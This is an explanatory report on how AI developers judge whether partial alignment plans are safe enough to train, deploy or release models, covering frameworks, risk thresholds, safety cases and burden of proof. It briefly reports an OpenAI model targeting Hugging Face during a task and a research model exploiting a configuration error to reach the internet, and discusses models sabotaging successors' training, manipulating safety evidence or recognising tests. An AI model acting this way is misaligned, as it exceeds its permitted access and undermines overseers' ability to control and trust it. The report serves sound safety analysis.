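# How alignment researchers decide a plan is good enough to proceed with

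## What is being decided when a plan is called good enough?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend and stay open to human correction. An alignment plan is a proposed way to achieve this. For example, a plan might be to train a model to refuse harmful requests, then test it for deception, monitor its work, and shut it down if the monitoring reveals a problem. Nobody has a complete and proven plan for systems much more capable than today's. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, therefore work from partial plans with known gaps, such as unsolved problems or untested assumptions. They repeatedly have to decide whether a partial plan is good enough to proceed with.

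Some of the gaps are missing safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, contains no worked-out safeguards for models at its highest level of ability. OpenAI's rule in that case was to halt development until it had specified some. Other gaps concern what tests can show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without the company knowing. Nobody can directly observe that such misalignment is absent, so Anthropic argues from its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train badly behaved ones, its training processes and its alignment tests. It lists several limitations of this argument, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may notice more often than it thinks that someone is testing them.

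Developers give two main reasons for not waiting until the gaps close. The first is that AI does good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) cites scientific discovery, medical treatment and defence against cyberattacks, though it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is competition, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

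### What "proceed" can mean

The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run. A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, while trying to complete a task. Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that a month later, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and had paused work with Astra, an upcoming model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions.) Training stopped again in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited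 internet access.

Internal use comes next. OpenAI employees can give a model access to the internet and to company systems once its behaviour and its monitors have passed tests. Anthropic worries most at this stage about sabotage, since a model that does much of a developer's work could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. In its August report, Anthropic judges that customers' use of its models is less likely than its own use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows of or that appears only in certain contexts.

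Releasing a model adds the risk of misuse by strangers, at a scale no internal test reproduces. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a pause in November 2026 on the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The most far-reaching decision is to defer to AI systems, letting them do nearly all the remaining safety research and make the related decisions. People would then depend on AI systems to analyze whether those same systems are safe. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence for risk assessments once models do much of the research behind them, because the models might have manipulated that evidence.

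A plan can be adequate for one of these steps and inadequate for the next. For a model that can automate serious cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework requires strong security controls during development, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and safeguards against misuse before release. The acceptable level of risk can also differ between steps. Anthropic has to explain in its reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a training run, which mostly produces a new model and some knowledge, has different benefits from a released product with millions of users. Outsiders can check some of these decisions better than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on release, although the most advanced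 systems often go into internal use first.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. These frameworks date from September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy and the research group METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general account of such policies. Their core was a commitment to have specific safeguards in place if a model reached a specific level of ability, called a capability threshold.

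METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* illustrates the rule with biological weapons. Suppose tests show that a model could help someone build one. To build the model safely, the developer needs information security good enough to stop thieves from taking its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If its security falls short, it protects the weights as well as it can and stops developing further models of that kind until its security improves. Before deploying the model, even internally, the developer also needs restrictions that reliably keep users from getting that help, and without them it keeps the model out of use. METR wanted a policy to cover the dangerous abilities that set the limits, the protections each calls for, the tests that give early warning, the response when protections fall short (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to verify that the developer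 keeps its commitments.

Much of the rule's appeal was political. People who expected catastrophe and people who thought such worries premature could both support it, since development would stop only if the dangerous abilities appeared. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's version also committed the company to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

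All this depends on someone being able to tell when the "if" condition has been met. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and by the time they finished, stronger models were available.

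The same problem arose in November 2026 over a threshold for AI research, which a developer reaches when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic judged in one document, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet this threshold, then declared the threshold met one day after that document's date, based on the future models it expected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were already past the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without posing an unacceptable risk. The threshold marks when a developer should act, but judging whether the plan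 is good enough requires a further standard.

### Five standards

The most familiar standard from other industries is a limit on risk, or risk threshold. It sets how likely and how severe a harm a decision-maker will accept, and it normally applies to the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, called residual risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This limit does not depend on how safe competitors' aircraft are.

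Strength of evidence is how well a developer can support the claim that the risk is low. Two developers may both put the risk at 1 in 10,000, one from long records of similar systems and the other from an informal vote. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes this documentation will one day amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

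Someone who compares alternatives asks whether the world would be safer if the developer held back. They estimate marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, so the result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models as baselines. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival.

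Reversibility is how far a decision can be undone if it turns out to be wrong. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting also keeps the choice open until the developer knows more, a benefit that decision theorists call "option value". Developers already consider irreversibility in their frameworks. One of OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and Anthropic's August report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

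Finally, a plan may be acceptable because people can correct it along the way. This differs from reversibility because even a mistake that is easy to undo stays in place if nobody notices it. Correction requires a warning, enough time and somebody willing to act. OpenAI designed one of its monitoring systems to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Maundrill. A separate control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes. A 30-minute wait for an alert is short if a model's behaviour is drifting over weeks of training, but it may be far too long during a cyberattack.

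### Stated and inferred standards

A developer states a standard when it writes down, before the decision, what would count as good enough. A stated standard often relies on an unstated one. In its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group judges what is sufficient, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. The group weighs the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models, but the framework sets no probability of severe harm below which the safeguards count as sufficient.

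An outsider has to infer a developer's limit on risk from what it accepts and what it turns down. This inference is weaker than it looks. If a company takes a step that it believes carries a 2% chance of disaster, its limit may be 2% or higher, or it may have no limit and think the alternatives are worse. Refusals help narrow this down. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026 because it needed more time to meet safety standards, so those standards could at least stop a release. A developer's actual standards may still be stricter or looser than its written ones. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it to.

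People also disagree about whether a standard was ever stated. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying that the earlier policy, unlike any vaguer promises the company might have made, was an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. On that reading, the policy was the standard, and no one had to infer one from the company's conduct.

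### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a partial plan for its next system and estimates a 2% chance that the plan will end in irrecoverable catastrophe. Its only rival, if allowed to go first, would proceed with a 5% chance of the same outcome.

The plan fails under a limit of 1 in 10,000, because its 2% risk is 200 times too high. It passes if it only has to be safer than the rival, whose risk is 5%. Both judgments use the same estimates, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement, which is over whether to judge the plan by how much danger it involves or by whether it is less dangerous than the rival.

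The comparison also depends on what the rival does if the developer goes first, which the example leaves vague. If the rival then stays out, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it goes ahead anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%, which is worse than the 5% risk if only the rival goes ahead. Going first lowers the total risk only if it has more than about a 39% chance of keeping the rival out.

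Applying the evidence standard would require knowing where the 2% came from and whether a competent outsider would reach a similar figure.

The example also gives too little detail to judge whether the developer's next step is reversible. The catastrophe is irrecoverable by definition, but the step that might lead to it need not be. That depends on whether the developer is about to train the system, use it internally, release it or hand research over to it; whether the developer could still shut down every copy afterwards; and whether the system's effects, such as successors it helped to train, would outlast the shutdown. The rival's timeline also matters, because it determines how long the developer can wait before losing the chance to go first.

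The missing facts about correction are whether the failure would give signs in advance, how likely the monitors are to catch them, and how long people would have between the first sign and the point of no return. It is also unclear whether the company would stop with a rival close behind. Another fact, easy to overlook, is whether the 2% already allows for correction. If it does, counting correction again would make the plan look safer than it is. If it does not, and monitoring would avert three in four catastrophes, the risk falls to 0.5%, which is still 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Correction would have to succeed 99.5% of the time to meet that limit.

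## How low does the risk have to be?

Aviation and nuclear regulators publish limits on the risk they will accept, but the leading AI developers give no comparable figure for catastrophe in their safety frameworks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that developers should start to define such limits and that regulators should eventually take over. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable. The wording let them define that point by what a model can do, and most of the thresholds that followed are defined this way.

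### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training, but it is a very rough guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

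Capability thresholds are a better guide, because a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen will not cause that harm. Testers can also measure abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. But the harm also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society can defend itself.

A risk threshold takes all of this into account because it applies to the harm itself. For instance, a developer might limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. In principle this is the best basis for deciding whether a system needs more safeguards, but Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

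### Two ways to use a limit

Most industries apply risk thresholds directly. Before a risky step, a company estimates the risk and compares it with a limit it fixed in advance. If the estimate is above the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. It can also set several limits, so that crossing a lower one means notifying the board or a regulator and crossing a higher one means stopping.

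The indirect method applies the risk limit earlier, when the developer sets its capability thresholds. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it. For each new model, the developer then only has to check the model's abilities and safeguards.

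In an example with invented numbers, a developer will accept two expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model makes possible. (Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability.) It estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for an attack, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people on average. A model that enabled 1 in 10,000 of these groups to succeed where it would otherwise have failed would cause 0.002 extra attacks a year, or two expected deaths, so the developer sets its capability threshold at that level. A stronger model that did the same for 1 group in 100 would cause 200 expected deaths a year. The developer could release that model only with safeguards that stopped at least 99% of the groups.

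### The case for and against

A risk threshold lets a developer measure biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it sets capability thresholds separately for each field, it may tolerate far more danger in one than in another without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also guards against motivated reasoning, since a company with a finished model has strong reasons to judge the model's risk acceptable. Regulators can also impose a risk limit without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much risk they will take. It suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, each with its own required safeguards.

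The main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate, because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for a developer to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem and that regulators can specify which harms count.

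A fixed limit also tempts companies to lower their risk estimates, since they cannot move the limit itself. Regulators could check the estimates themselves or require outside assessors. They could also require companies to have different people estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make the total harder to manipulate. Setting a limit also means deciding how much to value a life, or future generations, and people disagree about both. But developers already make these judgments, without saying so, whenever they release a model.

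Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. A developer could exceed its risk threshold and still proceed if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it also gives a company an excuse whenever an estimate is inconvenient. As a safeguard, they suggest that exceeding a threshold should trigger mandatory measures, such as more tests or a regulator's right of veto.

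### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours comes from. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight-hours. The goal was to get below one per 10 million. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each failure was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) also puts the standard in words, defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type.

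The aviation limit was based on a record of real accidents and a target for improving on it, but AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these figures, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this principle vague and say that it can stifle innovation.

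The United States took longer to settle on figures. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how regulators licensed reactors for years without directly addressing "how safe is safe enough?". They had no method for quantifying a reactor's overall risk until 1975. Early proposals also show that a probability means little until someone defines the harm. In 1973, regulatory staff suggested a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year for a serious accident, meaning one that exposed people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed. In 1976, the regulator's advisory committee proposed the same figure, but for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

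The committee called for quantitative goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. It accepted that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and wanted numbers to compare that judgment against. Its trial version paired each upper limit with a stricter goal and gave extra weight to rare accidents that would kill many people at once.

The NRC eventually tied its goals to the dangers people already face. The risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person nearby should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year (an invented figure), the limit for the plant would be 1 in 2,000,000 each year. The goals were not binding, but they influenced the NRC's later decisions about whether existing plants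 needed upgrades. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a precedent for using risk thresholds indirectly.

These limits have different units, and a limit covering a smaller part of the risk has to be stricter. US regulators of rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in 1,000,000, for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same overall. An AI developer would have to say whether its limit covers one model, one year or everything it ever builds. Suppose that developers took 20 dangerous decisions a year for ten years, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2%. (These numbers are invented too.)

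### When the harm could reach everyone

A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. The same figure is reassuring near a nuclear plant because it is the risk to one person, and few people live nearby. If 10,000 neighbours each faced that risk every year, we would expect one death per century. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would allow 800,000 expected deaths.

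Other industries have limits for accidents with many victims, but the limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities from 1 in 1,000,000 per year down to 1 in 100 billion. If a regulator allowed the same number of expected deaths per year from an accident that killed 8 billion people, the limit would fall between 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 quadrillion per year. Dutch nuclear regulators are stricter still about large accidents. In their formula, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely. Extended to 8 billion deaths, far beyond its intended use, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year.

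Even expected deaths may understate the harm, because they leave out everyone who would have lived later. But Koessler and colleagues point out that larger benefits can justify a looser limit. If an AI system saved a million lives a year, some people would accept 8,000 expected deaths in return. No existing industry is a good guide to this tradeoff. Maritime regulators decided how much benefit should offset a death by looking at aviation, where they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute, such as advances in basic science. Many of the people at risk would also never have agreed to the tradeoff, which is a reason for regulators, rather than developers, to set the limit.

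### What developers and the EU require

Anthropic wants the industry to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". It recommends that developers argue, for example, that access to their models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It does not say how large an increase would be significant. Anthropic promises to use its own Risk Reports to analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and weigh it against the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

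The numbers in Anthropic's policy don't specify how low the risk has to be. Part of its threshold for automated research is a model's ability to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Another threshold is based on severity and concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, contains a more precise figure. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This threshold defines which harms count as severe, but it doesn't limit how likely they may be. An incident that kills 51 people counts as severe whether its probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

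OpenAI deploys a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", allowing for a safety margin. It considers the probability of harm but gives no acceptable figure, and neither does its Preparedness Framework. As a safety margin, for example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

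In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company considers how well the model's safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often similar harms have occurred and what other developers' models already offer. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and gives no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

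Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, must be more explicit about their method. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they define measurable tiers for the main risks based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk to these tiers. They must also explain why their criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The criteria must include a safety margin for later gains in ability, tests that miss something and safeguards that people get around. Signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

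CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose their own level of acceptable risk under the Code, but they have to choose it before deciding to deploy. This offers some protection against excuses made in hindsight. A company can still meet the rules on acceptance criteria without naming a probability.

All three developers thus have capability thresholds that are not based on a published risk limit. Outsiders cannot check whether a threshold for biological weapons is as strict as one for cyberattacks, or how much risk either allows.

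### Why very low estimates are hard to support

If a developer adopted a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, it would need an argument that its plan met the limit. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show why such arguments rarely support the numbers they produce. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming the reasoning is correct, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can be far larger than the calculated probability.

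Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things happening together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

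Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only term the argument itself supplies. With invented numbers, suppose it is 1 in 1,000,000, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The calculation is then:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

That is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the argument. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation to 1 in a billion would barely change the total. The total cannot be lower than the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is.

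Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the real rate of serious error is probably higher. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

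Their closest parallel to a developer's safety argument concerns a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that the physicists had missed. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. With this corrected, the estimated risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was right even though their argument was flawed.

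Ord and colleagues then consider the Large Hadron Collider. With a world population of 6.5 billion, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require a probability of catastrophe below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for a figure that low. Physicists' own estimates of the risk could be much lower. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks, though nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a figure.

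A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than a moderate estimate, but an estimate close to zero can hardly fall any further. Correcting for possible flaws matters little when the estimate is already high. If a developer puts the risk of its plan at 2%, a 1% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk given a flaw would only raise the total to about 2.1%. The argument doesn't forbid every action, according to Ord and colleagues. Without a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, for example, dropping one is no more dangerous than holding on to it.

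The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the safety argument is flawed. A critic can remove the problem by setting this risk close to zero, and the Brookhaven case shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The dispute is then about how dangerous the activity would seem if nobody had offered a safety argument. A low estimate is easier to defend for a collider than for AI systems more capable than people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of disaster from such systems are far from tiny.

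One way developers can lower the total risk is to offer several independent arguments, as physicists did when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. They argued that such black holes would decay, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the invented example, adding a second independent argument with its own 1% chance of a flaw would reduce the chance of both being flawed to 1 in 10,000. If the risk were still 1% when both were flawed, the contribution from flaws would fall to 1 in 1,000,000. Arguments about AI may not be independent, however, since a model that recognizes tests could undermine several of them at once.

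The other way is to limit the damage if the argument turns out to be wrong. The US nuclear regulator's advisory committee did this in its trial goals. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, so it also proposed a limit on how often a melted core would lead to a large release of radiation.

### Can a limit help if nobody can measure the risk?

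No one has observed how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so any estimate depends heavily on judgment. Comparing that estimate with a precise limit can make a guess look like a measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that rough estimates are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on either. When people have to make a decision, and doing nothing is just one of the options, they have to use the estimates they have.

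This is a good reason to use expert judgment, but it does not show that experts must give probabilities, which some decision rules do not need. The indirect method is a better defence of risk thresholds. In the biological example, suppose that the developer is unsure whether 20 or 200 groups a year would attempt an attack. To stay within two expected deaths, its safeguards for the stronger model would have to stop 99% of attempts if there were 20 groups, and 99.9% if there were 200. The developer can therefore turn its uncertainty about the threat into a range of targets for its safeguards and, if it is cautious, aim for the stricter end. The calculation also shows which assumption matters most, so that the developer or a government can investigate it.

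The indirect method still requires estimates, and a bad estimate built into a capability threshold will distort every decision that relies on that threshold. But the developer makes these estimates before it has a particular model to release, so outsiders have time to challenge them. The method works best when a risk has parts that people can study separately, such as the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards. It is much weaker for a misaligned system that hides its intentions, because there may be no past cases to use in estimating any of the steps.

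While risk estimates remain this rough, a limit is more useful for rejecting plans than for approving them. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a plan with an estimated 2% risk fails unless the estimate is at least 200 times too high. A plan with an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 meets the limit, but its actual risk would exceed the limit if the estimate were too low by more than a factor of two.

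## How strong does the evidence of safety have to be?

If a developer estimates the risk of its plan at 1 in 20,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, someone still has to judge whether the evidence behind the estimate is good enough to show that the plan meets the limit. When that evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't proceed if it must show that its system is safe, but it can if critics must show that the system is dangerous.

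### The burden of proof

Other industries use both rules. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, while most software stays on sale until someone shows that it is harmful.

Developers of frontier AI are the natural party to carry the burden of proof because they hold most of the evidence, choose most of the tests and profit from going ahead. Releasing a dangerous system is also a worse mistake than delaying the benefits of a safe one, because the harm may be irreversible. But nobody can prove that a system will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a strict enough burden of proof amounts to a ban.

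One approach is to require stronger evidence as the danger grows. Under the recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if there is only a remote possibility that a developer's models could commit serious sabotage, the developer can make a fairly simple case for safety, based mainly on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add evidence about its safeguards and how its models tend to behave.

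Anthropic took on more of the burden of proof over time. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this judgment was more subjective than it would like and that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

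Governments have generally not required proof that AI is safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the early proposals probably overestimated how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. A developer can therefore require itself to prove that its AI is safe, while anyone who wants a law, or a pause by all developers, has to prove that AI is dangerous.

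### How a safety case works

A safety case is the most organized way to meet the burden of proof. It starts with a claim that names the system, the use and the harm, because a claim like "the model is safe" is too vague to test. Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a coding assistant. The claim could be that, over six months of internal coding work, the model will not secretly alter the training of its successor in a way that leads to catastrophe.

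The developer then breaks the claim into sub-claims that would together establish it. It might argue that it has found every way the model could alter the training, that its monitors would catch an attempt to use any of them, and that staff would stop the attempt before it took effect.

Each sub-claim needs evidence. For the routes, this could be an audit of the model's permissions. Researchers could test the monitors by instructing the model to tamper with the training and counting how often the monitors detect it. Fire drills could show how quickly staff respond.

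The developer also writes down its assumptions. The exercise is only informative if the model tries as hard as it would in a real attempt, and the monitors only help if they cover everything the model does. If someone gives the model wider permissions in the fourth month, the developer has to reopen the case. Writing the case out this way gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge and shows how doubts add up. If each of the three sub-claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

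The example relies on safeguards, which prevent harm from a model that might otherwise cause it. Researchers can test safeguards by attacking them, but even a well-tested safeguard does nothing when it is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Better attacks would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was in an assumption about where the filters were running.

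A developer can also argue from inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is the easiest argument to make about weak models. A system that loses track of a task after ten steps cannot carry out a plan that takes a thousand. But the argument stops working as models improve, and it requires testers to get the model to show everything it can do.

The remaining type of argument is that the model is not inclined to cause harm. This is the hardest to support because it concerns behaviour in situations nobody has tested. In practice, it often depends on an argument from inability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses alignment tests and experience with earlier models to argue that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It then argues that the model cannot undermine those tests, partly because it is unreliable on complex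 tasks. Making the model more reliable would make it more useful but weaken that part of the argument.

### The zone of ambiguity

Sometimes a developer can neither make a safety case nor show that its system is dangerous. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". In its main example, its models passed quick biology tests, but the results didn't establish whether the risk was low or high. The company switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

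A model's success on a written test does not show that a person could use its answers to make a weapon. Growing cells or handling a virus takes manual skill, and a novice may fail at a step that the test leaves out. Anthropic therefore supported a large "wet-lab" trial, in which people do real laboratory work. The trial was a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance to isolate the effect being tested. The results were inconclusive, and stronger models had already appeared.

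Even a well-run trial like this can be inconclusive. In an invented example, 100 novices attempt a difficult procedure with a model's help and 100 attempt it without. Eight in the first group succeed, compared with five in the second. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +10. The model might make no difference, or it might triple the success rate. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would cost more and probably take longer, so its results would apply to an even older model.

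In May 2025, the ambiguity was tolerable because Anthropic could add the safeguards by itself at a reasonable cost. The next levels of protection are much more demanding. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer that accepted the burden of proof at that level might have to stop for years because of inconclusive evidence.

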